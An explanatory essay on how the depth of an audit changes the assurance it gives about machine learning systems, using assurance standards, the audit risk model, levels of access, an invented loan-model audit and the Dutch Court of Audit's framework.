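# How the depth of an audit changes what it can assure about a machine learning system

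## What an audit of a machine learning system is, and what assurance means

A machine learning system is software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Banks, hospitals, employers and governments use such systems to score applicants, flag patients and pick people for investigation. In an audit, someone systematically examines the system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. Some auditors read the documents and interview a few staff, while others run their own tests on the data, code and trained model. Both may report finding no problem, but their reports don't deserve the same confidence.

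### From data to decisions

An insurer that sets car premiums might use a model trained on past customers' ages, addresses, cars and later claims. Its developers first choose a target, the quantity to predict, such as the cost of a customer's claims over the coming year. The model is a mathematical formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, from a few dozen in a simple model to billions in a large language model. During training, a program repeatedly runs past customers' records through the formula, compares the predictions with the actual costs, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The developers then test the model on records they kept out of training, because a model can fit its training records closely and still predict badly for new people. If they are satisfied with the results, the insurer connects the model to its quoting software, which uses it to predict each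 new customer's cost from their details.

Faults can enter anywhere along this path. The target may be a poor measure of what the organisation cares about. Old records may describe a town that has since changed. A postcode may act as a proxy variable, an input that stands in for an attribute the developers left out, such as ethnicity.

The usual division of the work into six lifecycle stages comes from CRISP-DM, a standard process for data-mining projects that auditors have since borrowed to organise their own checks:

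- **Business understanding:** the organisation decides what problem the model should solve and what would count as success.
- **Data understanding:** developers gather the records and look for gaps, errors and skew.
- **Data preparation:** they clean, join and select the data and turn them into inputs.
- **Modelling:** they choose a type of model and train it.
- **Evaluation:** they test the trained model against the original goal.
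- **Deployment:** the organisation puts the model to use and watches how it performs.

### What sets an audit apart

A benchmark test runs a model on a fixed set of tasks and produces a score, usually so that people can compare models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any measurement of a system's properties and "verification" for checking whether a claim is true. An audit can draw on both, but it must end in a judgement about whether information is accurate or a standard is met. A benchmark score of 91 per cent becomes audit evidence only once someone has decided what the system should achieve and in what use. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, makes a similar distinction. It excluded papers that studied fairness or performance without a specific system to examine or anyone to hold to account,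 and still counted 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022.

A certification states that a product or an organisation meets a published standard. An audit normally supplies the evidence, but the certificate shows only the outcome, so its worth depends on what the standard covers. ISO 42001, for example, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. Accredited certificates to that standard can cover model development as well as products, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Even when a certificate covers development, a well-managed process can still produce a faulty model.

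The line between an audit and an internal check is harder to draw. Diakopoulos (2026) suggests in *Auditing AI Behavior* that "evaluation" is the better word when the product team examines its own system. Birhane and colleagues count an examination by employees of the same company as an audit if those employees work separately enough from the engineers who built the system. However, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders tend not to trust internal audits, partly because companies rarely publish the results.

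Researchers use the term "external audit" differently, so a reader who sees it on a report still needs to find out who paid for the audit. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call a firm hired by the audited company an "external" auditor. Birhane and colleagues call such a firm "internal" because it has a contract with the company, and use "external" only for auditors without one.

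### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is the justified confidence that an audit's conclusion gives the people who rely on it. The vocabulary comes from accounting, where the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) recognises two levels of assurance. The board's standard *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers engagements on subjects other than past financial statements, such as sustainability reports or compliance with a law, which makes it the nearest established model for a conclusion about software.

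For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects," with the law in question. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and words the conclusion negatively: based on the work done, "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the entity broke the law. For the insurer, the positive form would be an opinion that the premiums follow its published fairness policy, and the negative form would be a statement that the auditor found no sign of a breach. The negative statement can be true either because there is no breach or because the auditor didn't look where the breach was.

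The wording reflects how much work the auditor did. An auditor giving limited assurance may examine fewer items, rely more on questioning staff and comparing figures broadly, and do little or no testing of the organisation's controls. They may use quarterly data where a fuller engagement would use monthly data. If a number looks odd, they may only need to ask about it and weigh the answer.

The IAASB sets the same threshold of materiality for limited and reasonable assurance, and counts a fault as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the people using the report. The board doesn't accept missing evidence as a reason to change from a reasonable to a limited assurance engagement. An auditor who can't get the evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. This rule matters for machine learning because companies often keep the model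 and its training data to themselves.

Limited assurance also covers a wide range, from raising users' confidence to a degree that is clearly more than inconsequential to just short of reasonable assurance. Because the range is so wide, the auditor has to summarise the procedures, ordinarily in more detail than a reasonable assurance report would need. Reasonable assurance itself falls short of certainty, since auditors test selectively and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), from Kenya's institute of public accountants (ICPAK), describes a newer sustainability standard that has the same two levels and the same positive and negative conclusions. For AI companies, Brundage and colleagues have proposed a four-level scale.

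### The audit risk model

Auditors of financial statements split the chance of wrongly giving a clean opinion into parts. The PCAOB's *AS 1101*, a standard from the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies, defines three that carry over fairly directly to machine learning. Inherent risk is the chance that a material fault would arise if there were no checks. It would be high for a model that predicts a rare event from patchy records. Control risk is the chance that the organisation's own checks, such as code review and validation, fail to prevent or catch the fault. Detection risk is the chance that the audit's tests miss a material fault that exists.

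The PCAOB standard describes audit risk only as a function of these parts. The textbook version, set out in AccountingTools' *Audit risk model definition*, multiplies them:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The three risks are multiplied because all three things have to go wrong together. An archived PCAOB standard describes audit risk this way, as adverse events occurring jointly. Strictly, the second and third risks are conditional probabilities. Control risk is the chance that the checks miss a fault that has arisen, and detection risk is the chance that the audit misses a fault that got past the checks.

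Suppose an auditor puts inherent risk at 0.8 and control risk at 0.5. The chance that the system has a material fault when the audit starts is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the auditor will tolerate an audit risk of 0.05, detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125, so the tests must catch at least seven in eight such faults. If the auditor will tolerate an audit risk of 0.2, detection risk can be as high as 0.5, so the tests can miss half the faults. The second case is one way to picture limited assurance, although the standards attach no number to either limited or reasonable assurance.

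(The 0.05 is the chance before anyone knows the result. For someone holding a clean report the chance of a fault is somewhat higher. If the auditor never raises a false alarm, 65 audits in 100 end in a clean report and 5 of those 65 are wrong, which is about 8 per cent.)

Deeper testing lowers only detection risk. Rerunning the insurer's tests can't change the chance that a fault arose (inherent risk) or improve the checks the developers ran a year earlier (control risk). The auditor can only estimate those two risks, and the higher the estimates, the lower detection risk has to be. If both are 1, the audit is the only protection left, and an audit risk of 0.05 requires a detection risk of 0.05. A company with poor internal checks therefore needs a deeper audit than a careful company to get the same assurance.

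The risks in the formula are hard to quantify. Even for conventional subjects, the IAASB treats them as a question of professional judgement "rather than a matter capable of precise measurement". Machine learning makes each factor harder to estimate. Estimating inherent risk requires a base rate, and there is no long record of comparable audited systems to derive one from. Verma and colleagues note that AI auditing lacks the settled metrics of financial or healthcare auditing. They also describe developers who regard documentation as optional, which leaves an auditor guessing at control risk.

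An auditor can calculate detection risk in simple cases. If a fault affects one customer in 1,000 at random, and the auditor draws customers at random and recognises the fault on sight, the chance of missing it in *n* draws is 0.999 to the power *n*. That chance is 37 per cent after 1,000 draws, and reducing it to 12.5 per cent takes 2,079 draws. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor's chosen threshold corresponds to a rate of false alarms or of missed faults.

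That works when the criterion is precise and the auditor can sample from real use. But many faults cluster in unusual inputs, and Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so auditors use rules of thumb to choose which ones to try. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw, which makes the true detection risk much higher than any sampling formula would give. The factors are also hard to estimate separately, because the blind spot that led to a fault may well have affected the company's checks and the documents it gives the auditor.

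*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes quantifying the risk attached to an audit criterion as a goal for the future. Any such number would also become outdated. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) compares the kinds of review a company might run on itself, and rates audits of the model as the strongest direct signal about dangerous capabilities but also as the ones whose assurance decays fastest. For now, the formula is mostly useful for judging roughly which risk looks high and how much testing that calls for.

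### Four kinds of access

The tests an auditor can run depend on the access the company gives. Three of the usual terms for levels of access, "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box", come from software security. Casper and colleagues added the fourth, "outside-the-box".

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs to the model and see its outputs, and nothing else | Running test sets; trying by hand to provoke failures |
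| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information, such as output probabilities, logs or intermediate results | Searching for failures with the probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | The ability to inspect and run the trained model itself, including its parameters | Faster automated searches for failures; study of the model's internal workings; further training to bring out hidden capabilities |
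| Outside-the-box | What surrounds the model: training data, code, documentation, internal test results and deployment details | Checking the data and the developers' choices; aiming tests at likely weak points |

Black-, grey- and white-box access are increasing levels of access to a model. Outside-the-box access is separate from these levels, and an auditor can have a lot of one kind and none of the other. For example, an auditor who has every parameter of the insurer's model but has never seen the training records can't assess those records.

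Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, show the difference with an imagined audit of an insurance agency. With only black-box access, the auditor submits made-up applications and finds that customers in certain parts of town consistently get higher quotes. Then, with access to the agency's systems and development practices, the auditor finds that the quotes are higher because the model relies on old data from a time when those districts had unusually many young drivers, and so more reported accidents. The outside tests established the disparity, but the auditor couldn't have learned from them what the agency needed to fix.

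Writers define the categories of access differently. Casper and colleagues class source code as outside-the-box access, while Diakopoulos counts it as white-box, and the glossary of Brundage and colleagues also includes training data under white-box. Casper and colleagues also describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which the auditor can run any process on the model through an interface but can't copy its parameters. This permits nearly every white-box test and addresses companies' main worry, theft. An audit report is therefore more useful if it lists what the auditor received than if it only labels the access "white-box" or "black-box".

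### What depth is made of

Two kinds of audit are common. A high-level review relies on documents, interviews and the audited party's own figures. In an expert technical examination, specialists inspect data, code or the trained model, and rerun or design tests themselves. "Depth" here covers four separate things that don't always increase together, so calling the first kind shallow and the second deep oversimplifies the difference.

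Access limits what an auditor could find, and how much of that the auditor does find depends on skill. A team that has the full parameters but nobody able to analyse them will end up sending inputs and reading outputs, as it would without the parameters. The IAASB lets an auditor bring in outside experts to fill such a gap, but the auditor remains solely responsible for the conclusion. Time also matters because checking claims directly is slow, and Brundage and colleagues expect audits that rely on fewer assumptions to cost more and take longer.

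The remaining component is whether the auditor tests statements or accepts them. Under accounting standards, evidence that auditors obtain directly, such as by watching a control operate, is generally more reliable than an answer to a question about the control, and a record written at the time is generally more reliable than a later spoken account. An auditor can have months of access to a company's files, but if they spend that time reading the company's own test reports, their conclusion about the model still depends on the company's word.

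An auditor can start from a company's statement without accepting it as true. In what the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, the company measures its own system and the auditor gathers evidence on whether the result is right. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring. Either can support reasonable assurance. An auditor who recalculates the insurer's error rates from the raw records has tested them, even though the insurer published them first.

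An auditor's independence is separate from its access to the system, though in practice more of one often means less of the other. A consultancy that the developer chose and pays may have the parameters, the data and six months to work, and still have a reason to soften its findings. A journalist who sends queries to a public website has no obligation to the company but sees only outputs. Birhane and colleagues found that auditors with no formal tie to the company typically struggle to get the information that a thorough investigation needs. A contract would get them that information, but it would also tie them to the company.

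## A loan model audited stage by stage

*The Machine Learning Audit* (Clark, 2018) proposed that auditors work through the six lifecycle stages of CRISP-DM. Auditors had no standard procedure for machine learning at the time. Clark was then a principal machine learning auditor at the American bank Capital One and wrote in the journal of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors. The paper's central claim is that a high-level review of the six stages gives some assurance, and that a deeper review of each stage by specialists gives more. Clark preferred this to relying on software that explains a model's predictions, because such software covers only the finished model, not the process that produced it.

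According to Clark, a thorough check of data preparation, modelling and evaluation usually requires knowledge of programming, databases, linear algebra, probability, statistics and calculus. But any auditor can run one of the most important tests without these skills, by feeding made-up cases into the model with some help from the developers and checking the outputs. Because it includes this test, Clark's high-level review goes a little deeper than one based only on documents and interviews.

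An invented example shows what each depth of audit could catch. Suppose a bank makes small unsecured loans to people with short credit histories. Its developers have trained a model on past loans, three in ten of which ended in default. The bank approves applicants the model predicts will repay. A generalist auditor, who understands the bank's controls but can't program, reads the documents and interviews staff. A specialist gets the data, the code and the trained model. The developers have made an honest mistake at every stage, and none of the mistakes appears in their documents.

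### From lending policy to training data

Clark expects business understanding to be "relatively straightforward" for an auditor. The generalist asks for the project proposal and the minutes of the meeting that approved it, and gets a signed definition that puts a loan in default once it is 90 days overdue. The specialist reads the code that labels each past loan as repaid or defaulted, and works out the labels again from the repayment ledger. Most of them match, but when customers had trouble repaying, the bank often rolled their debt into a new loan. This closed the old loan, and the code counts every closed loan as repaid. The model has therefore learned to treat some of the bank's worst risks as good customers. The written definition was sound, so the specialist found the fault only by comparing the code with the ledger.

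For data understanding, the generalist obtains a list of the model's inputs and the system each came from, and sees that ethnicity isn't on it. They can also find a weakness in the data without technical help, by asking what happened to the applicants the bank turned down. Nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid, so the training records describe only people the bank chose to lend to. *Audit Program on Artificial Intelligence (AI)-driven Credit Risk Models* (De Palma, Di Maria and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests that a group at the Italian bank UniCredit designed for internal auditors, uses this gap to illustrate how unrepresentative data can make a credit model unfair.

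The specialist starts with a table of correlations between the inputs, as Clark suggests. The table compares two inputs at a time, so it may not reveal a proxy variable that several inputs form together. The specialist also trains a small model to predict ethnicity from the loan model's inputs, using data from customers who stated their ethnicity in a survey. Its predictions are far more accurate with postcode, phone contract and length of residence together than with any one of them, so the three inputs combined can act as a proxy for ethnicity.

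When preparing data, developers often standardise each column of numbers by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that columns on different scales become comparable. Clark illustrates this with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The generalist asks for a description of the preparation steps and finds standardisation among them. The specialist reruns the preparation from the raw files and inspects the columns before and after each step.

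At this bank, branches that joined in a merger recorded monthly income, while all the others recorded annual income. Suppose four customers each earn 36,000 a year, but two are recorded as 36,000 and two as 3,000. The mean is 19,500 and the standard deviation about 19,050, so the first two are standardized to +0.87 and the other two to −0.87. Four equal earners therefore enter the model as two high earners and two low earners. The finished column has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as the document specifies, but it no longer has the units that would have revealed the mistake.

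### Copies in the test set

Clark's checklist for the modelling stage includes an "extremely important" check of whether the developers split their data into training and test sets. The split helps expose overfitting, a close fit to the training records that doesn't carry over to new people. The generalist asks about it and receives two truthful documents: a page describing a random split, with 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing, and a report of 87.2 per cent accuracy on the test set.

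However, the developers had earlier joined the loan records to a list of bank accounts, which duplicated every loan whose customer held two accounts. Their 10,000 records cover only 7,500 loans, of which 5,000 appear once and 2,500 appear twice. Half of the records therefore have a duplicate. Because the random split sends 80 per cent of records to the training set, a test record's duplicate has an 80 per cent chance of being in the training set. On average, 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent of the test records are copies of records the model trained on.

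| Test records | Number | Accuracy | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of training records | 800 | 98% | 784 |
| New to the model | 1,200 | 80% | 960 |
| All | 2,000 | 87.2% | 1,744 |

Future applicants will all be new to the model, so the bank should expect 80 per cent accuracy. Since 70 per cent of these customers repay, predicting that everyone will repay would be right 70 per cent of the time. The model improves on that by 10 percentage points, while the report implies 17.2.

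A reviewer who only confirms that the split took place sees nothing wrong. Asking for a more modern practice, such as the cross-validation Clark recommends, doesn't help. In cross-validation, developers divide the data into several equal parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. With ten parts, a test record's twin has a 90 per cent chance of being in the training data. Test records with a twin in the training data then make up 45 per cent of the total, and if the two accuracy rates stay the same, the reported figure rises to 88.1 per cent.

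The specialist can find exact copies with a few lines of code that search the training set for each test record. Near-copies, such as a second application from the same customer a month later on a slightly higher salary, are harder to find. De Palma and colleagues recommend running the model on loans from after the training period, which would expose the problem even if nobody suspected copies. That sample would contain no copies or near-copies of the training records, and accuracy would drop to about 80 per cent.

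An alert generalist could notice a warning sign by also asking for the accuracy on the training set. It would be about 98 per cent, so the fall to 87.2 is a relative drop of 11 per cent. De Palma and colleagues investigate drops of more than 5 to 10 per cent, though they measure accuracy differently. But the developers might sincerely reply that some overfitting is normal, and the generalist could well stop there. Alexiou (2021), in *Algorithms and the Auditor*, argues that auditors can bring in technical help but must themselves know "what must be compared". The generalist could have asked any programmer at the bank to compare the two sets of records, but only if they had thought that records might repeat.

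### Twenty-seven made-up applicants

Clark considers evaluation arguably the most important stage for an auditor, because a model can be 90 per cent accurate and still discriminate by race. In the test Clark proposes, the auditor submits made-up applicants to the model, covering every combination of three kinds of neighbourhood (affluent, middle-class and poor), three incomes (high, median and poverty level) and three ethnic groups.

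That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 applicants. The article's total of 84 is the number of ways to pick any three of the nine values, which may be where it came from. Most of those picks wouldn't describe an applicant, because they include combinations such as three incomes and no address.

The grid contains nine sets of three applicants who share a neighbourhood and an income and differ only in ethnicity, so a model that uses ethnicity directly would probably give different answers within a set. Clark also tells auditors to submit the same applicants several times to check that the answers are consistent. A generalist can do all this and obtain evidence that doesn't depend on the bank's own figures.

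But the invented bank's model has no field for ethnicity, so applicants who differ only in ethnicity get the same answer, and the 27 applicants reduce to nine distinct applications. The auditor might still notice that people in poor neighbourhoods do worse at the same income, which is close to Clark's example of racial discrimination through postcodes, but they would need to know who lives where to interpret it. They would also miss the combined effect of postcode, phone contract and length of residence unless they varied all three together.

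Clark says that auditors would need test values for a model's other inputs too. With five more inputs at three levels each, the grid grows to 6,561 applicants. A computer can score them quickly, but many would have combinations of inputs that are rare among real people. The number of queries needed depends on the size of the difference the auditor wants to detect. Made-up applicants also never took out a loan, so the grid can show that the model treats two of them differently, but not which one it has misjudged. Clark's suggestion that the results reveal the model's "practical accuracy" goes too far.

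The specialist compares the model's predictions with what customers actually did, using the 1,200 test records that were new to the model. The model is right 83 per cent of the time for the 900 customers aged 30 or over, but only 71 per cent of the time for the 300 younger ones, which averages out at the 80 per cent above. If young customers default as often as everyone else, the model does hardly better for them than the clerk who assumes that everyone repays. The generalist has only the overall accuracy figure and could not have found this gap by testing the model on made-up applicants.

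### After launch

For deployment, the generalist collects the launch approval, the signed results of user testing and the system's uptime figures. The specialist takes 1,000 applications from the live system's logs, runs them through a copy of the model, and compares the answers with the letters the bank sent. In 60 cases the model would have approved a loan that the bank refused. After a bad quarter, someone had added rules on top of the model, such as refusing anyone who had recently moved house.

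Clark calls this problem a "correction cascade" and makes an exception for it. When people keep patching a model's answers with rules, it becomes hard to tell which changes to the model would improve the results. The rules also make auditing harder, because testing the model alone no longer shows what decisions customers receive.

Otherwise, Clark writes, how and where a model is deployed is "less of a concern to the auditor" so long as it meets the service level and has the desired capabilities. De Palma and colleagues offer some support for this. When a bank builds and runs its models on one platform, developers can copy the trained model into the live system without rewriting its code, so auditors don't need to check that step as thoroughly. But under the same programme, auditors must still confirm that the live model gives the same results as the development version, and examine how the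 bank monitors it afterwards.

Clark's claim is weakest in its condition that the model still does what the bank wants, because no one can check that until after launch. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* argues the opposite, that many of the most consequential behaviours appear only once a system is in use. Data can shift, people can change their behaviour in response to the system, and a model's decisions can feed back into its later training data. This is a position paper and doesn't measure how often these things happen, but a lender is clearly exposed to all three. A recession can turn safe borrowers into risky ones, applicants can learn which answers get a loan, and the bank's next training set will contain only people this model approved.

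Continuous validation still applies to the bank's model, even though the model stopped learning before launch. *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025), which sets quality checks along the lifecycle, follows the international standard ISO 5338 in applying continuous validation to systems without continuous learning as well.

CRISP-ML(Q), which Stefan Studer and colleagues published in 2021, adapts CRISP-DM. It merges business and data understanding into a single phase and adds a final phase, monitoring and maintenance, in which developers check whether incoming data still resemble the training data and update the model when its performance falls. The Q stands for quality assurance. In each phase, developers set requirements, list what could go wrong and choose a method to reduce each risk.

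Monitoring is hard for the bank because a loan can take a year or more to go bad. By the time a fall in accuracy shows up in the repayment figures, the bank will have made many more loans with the same model. Changes in the applications are visible within weeks, so the bank should track those too. CRISP-ML(Q) is a guide for developers, not an audit standard, but a team that follows it leaves an auditor much more to examine. A generalist can confirm that the monitoring reports exist and that someone reads them. De Palma and colleagues would also have the auditor ask whether the bank did what its rules required when the figures crossed a limit in the past.

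### A fifth of the work

Clark also defends limited reviews by citing the Pareto principle, or 80/20 rule, which holds that 20 per cent of the work yields 80 per cent of the benefit. Clark concludes that auditors can provide "a high level of assurance" by examining an adapted version of the ordinary software development cycle. Clark's only source for the rule is an encyclopaedia's biography of Vilfredo Pareto, the economist it is named after. Clark doesn't define the benefit, and cites no case in which anyone audited a system at both depths and counted what each review found.

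On a generous reading of Clark's figure, a high-level review catches 80 per cent of material faults, so its detection risk is 0.2. Suppose, as in the earlier audit risk example, that a system has a 0.4 chance of containing a material fault when the audit starts. The audit risk is then 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, which is respectable for limited assurance but above the target of 0.05. So even if Clark's figure were right, the cheaper review wouldn't always be enough.

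We can't tell from the invented bank whether the figure is right, because the example deliberately includes a fault at every stage that takes a specialist to find. In a real organisation, the answer would depend on the mix of faults. If nobody owns the model, or nobody has thought about the applicants who were turned down, a few good interviews may well find the most important problems. But if the faults are in the code or the data, the same interviews could miss nearly all of them.

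*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* explains that auditors can judge how a company designed a control from its policies and procedures, but need interviews, incident records and technical evidence to judge whether it works. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX, where auditors who looked at actual operations found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures. It supports some use of quick reviews lasting six to eight weeks, but classes them as providing limited assurance.

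Technical work also isn't always the expensive part of an audit, contrary to Clark's rule. Searching for duplicate records takes a few minutes once someone has both files. Getting access to the files and finding a person who knows what to look for cost more. An auditor with a small budget might get more assurance by adding two or three cheap technical tests to the interviews than by leaving out technical work.

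### Audits that begin before the model exists

Financial auditors faced a similar choice when companies first automated their books. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) recounts that auditors in the 1950s kept using manual procedures, working "around the computer". The Equity Funding scandal of the 1970s, in which an American company had recorded fake insurance policies, helped move them towards auditing the systems directly.

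Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed an audit for a company's own staff to carry out during development and finish before launch. Its five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection, abbreviated as SMACTR. In scoping, the auditors ask what the system is for and whom it could harm, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. In mapping, they interview the engineers, record who is responsible for what, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering for listing foreseeable failures. They then collect the project's documents, including a datasheet describing how each dataset came about and a model card giving the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. They test only after this, starting with the failures they consider most serious. In reflection, they compare the results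 with the company's stated principles and agree on fixes with the engineers.

This order puts documents to better use than a checklist does. In one of the framework's invented cases, a company wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. The datasheet shows that 77.8 per cent of the people in the training photographs are 45 or younger, so the auditors know to check whether the model works for older faces. Similarly, a datasheet for the loan records might have stated the numbers of loans and records, and a generalist could have seen that 7,500 and 10,000 don't match.

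Raji and colleagues also allow an audit to end in a decision not to build the system. Their second hypothetical case is a tool that screens families for child abuse, where a child may die if the tool misses a case and a false alarm may separate a family. They conclude that the company might stall or cancel the project. Clark's business understanding stage mainly covers the use case and which attributes belong in the model, and the auditor has no obvious occasion to ask whether the bank should automate refusals at all.

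The framework has other gaps. It concentrates on the period before launch, so it covers models that go wrong later less fully than CRISP-ML(Q) does. Companies can apply it in full or in a lighter form, but Raji and colleagues don't say how much less confidence the lighter form would justify. They also don't say how close a model's performance for different groups must be to count as acceptable, so a specialist who finds 83 per cent for older borrowers and 71 per cent for younger ones can't use the framework to judge whether the gap is too large.

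### From checklists to repeatable tests

In *Time to audit your AI algorithms*, Sandu, Wiersma and Manichand (2022) tried to give internal auditors something more concrete by writing statements they can check, covering a model from initiation to retirement, with separate groups for monitoring and periodic review. One statement requires data to be unique, among other qualities, and would have prompted a question about duplicates. But the heading above it calls for documentation that describes data quality satisfactorily, so an auditor could accept a well-written page as proof. Another statement is harder to satisfy through documentation alone, because it requires that someone can replicate the implementation from the documentation. Sandu and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They think internal auditors should look both around and "through" a system, but find that the auditors' current role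 is to look around it.

CRISP-DM is still in use. *Machine Learning-Based Analysis of Critical Process Parameters Influencing Product Quality Defects* (2026) follows its six stages to predict casting defects in a foundry, and *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025) draws on Clark to explain what a machine learning audit is. Six stages are too coarse for large language models. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists 19 stages, including data labelling, fine-tuning, security testing, incident response and decommissioning. An auditor who followed Clark's list literally would have no particular reason to ask about several of these.

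The proposal for internal audit at AI companies pairs each kind of evidence with a way to test it. For a safety framework, for instance, the auditor looks for documented occasions when the framework stopped or changed a decision. A generalist could test the bank's lending policy the same way, and would learn more than by confirming that the policy exists. Other tests need a specialist, such as using a cryptographic fingerprint to verify that the company launched the same model it tested.

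De Palma and colleagues give the most technical detail. They object that CRISP-DM audits are often too high-level, with no detailed steps for auditing the algorithm, and neglect the risks of using a model in lending decisions. Clark did describe some steps, including the grid, but the UniCredit programme has many more and demonstrates several on a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. In one step, the auditors retrain a credit model without the borrower's age. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, falls only from 69.3 to 68.0 per cent. The auditors could not have learned this from documents, because nobody had built the second model before. They conclude that the bank should prefer the version without age.

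The same examples show how specialists can miss things. To test for overfitting, De Palma and colleagues compare the model's AUC on its training data, 71.95 per cent, with its AUC on 200 borrowers kept out of training, 69.3 per cent. The relative drop is under 4 per cent, so the model passes. They then draw 100 smaller samples from those 200 borrowers, and the drop exceeds 5 per cent in 36 of them. They reasonably conclude that there is no strong evidence of overfitting, but with so few borrowers the result depends a good deal on who is in the sample.

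De Palma and colleagues' fairness test is even weaker. Among borrowers whom the model rates as bad risks, 60.6 per cent of the men and 68.1 per cent of the women defaulted. They call the model fair because, according to a statistical test, chance could explain the gap. But if the true gap were as large as the one they observed, a test on this number of borrowers would detect it only about a third of the time. They warn in a footnote that auditors should check for this when a group is small, but they don't report doing so. Their table also covers all 1,000 borrowers, including the 800 the model was trained on, which is similar to the duplicate-records mistake.

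The programme also includes a rule for how deep to go. If the bank's internal validators, a separate team that checks models before use, haven't assessed a model, the auditors can examine every area in depth. If they have, the auditors can challenge the most relevant parts of that work or simply rely on it. That makes sense where validation has lowered control risk, but only if the validators did their own testing. Validators who received the developers' test set, including the copies, would also have arrived at 87.2 per cent, and auditors who relied on them would have reported the same wrong figure as confirmed by two teams.

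## Nine Dutch government algorithms checked against a common list

Supreme audit institutions independently check how governments spend public money. In 2020, those of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a white paper, *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, to show their auditors how to examine machine learning systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit also developed its own framework, and in 2022 used it to check nine algorithms that government bodies were already using. These algorithms affected real people's benefits, passports and traffic fines, unlike the invented bank's loan model.

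### The five-country white paper

According to *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the German audit office (Bundesrechnungshof), the five offices drew on their audits of ordinary software projects, a few pilot audits of machine learning, and published research. They updated the paper in 2023. Its main part is an audit catalogue that suggests which topics to examine, based on risk, and how to test them. An accompanying spreadsheet helps auditors put together a questionnaire for a particular system.

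*How to audit artificial intelligence models*, from the British National Audit Office, describes three recurring problems. Developers concentrate on improving a numerical score and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. The officials who own the model often don't tell the developers what they need, and may end up with a tool that slows routine work. Public bodies that lack the skills to build a model buy one from outside without understanding how to maintain it or keep it within the law.

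The white paper distinguishes two depths of audit. In a baseline audit, the auditors review the system's documentation, which requires a good grasp of the general principles of machine learning. In a thorough audit, they also test the code, data and model, which requires them to understand common programming languages and how developers implement models, and to be able to use suitable software tools. The National Audit Office adds a basic knowledge of cloud services, since many of these systems run on rented computers. The AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, a catalogue entry for the paper, describes the intended reader as an auditor with some knowledge of quantitative methods but no expertise in machine learning.

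Beckstrom, the Norwegian office's chief data scientist, writes in the summary *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* that an auditor does "not necessarily" need highly specialised knowledge. Much of the work resembles the audit of any other project. For example, an auditor can ask whether the agency has a clear goal for the system and whether anyone will be able to maintain it after the consultants leave.

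But Beckstrom adds the condition that the agency must have ample documentation and staff who understand the model. A baseline audit therefore works best on agencies that are already well run. If an agency has kept poor records, the auditor can usefully report that but learns little about the model. Under the accounting rules described earlier, the auditor also can't treat the missing evidence as a reason to settle for limited assurance.

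Some of the catalogue's checks fall between the two depths. Beckstrom suggests that an auditor with enough technical knowledge can use the documentation to test whether the model's development can be reproduced, and can train other models to see whether the agency chose a sensible one. The UniCredit auditors did something similar when they retrained a credit model without the borrower's age.

### How the Court chose and assessed the nine

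The Dutch framework first appeared in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021). It covers simple rule-based programs as well as machine learning, and groups its questions under five headings:

- **Governance and accountability:** whether the algorithm has a clear purpose and someone responsible for it.
- **Model and data:** the quality of the data, and how the organisation develops, uses and maintains the model.
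- **Privacy:** whether the organisation handles personal data lawfully.
- **IT general controls:** the ordinary protections around any software, such as access rights and back-ups.
- **Ethics:** human autonomy, fairness, prevention of harm, and transparency.

The Court's auditors thought people usually discuss the ethics of algorithms too theoretically, so they tied the ethical principles to concrete risks under the other four headings. Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues report in *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* that "model and data" was the hardest heading to write, because most of what is new about algorithms falls under it.

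For the 2022 audit, the Court looked for algorithms in current use that had a large impact on citizens and businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use. It also wanted different types of algorithm from different areas of government. Because the Court chose the nine partly for their risk, their failure rate is not an estimate of the rate across the Dutch government. All nine belonged to national bodies. Rotterdam's city audit office separately examined a local welfare fraud model.

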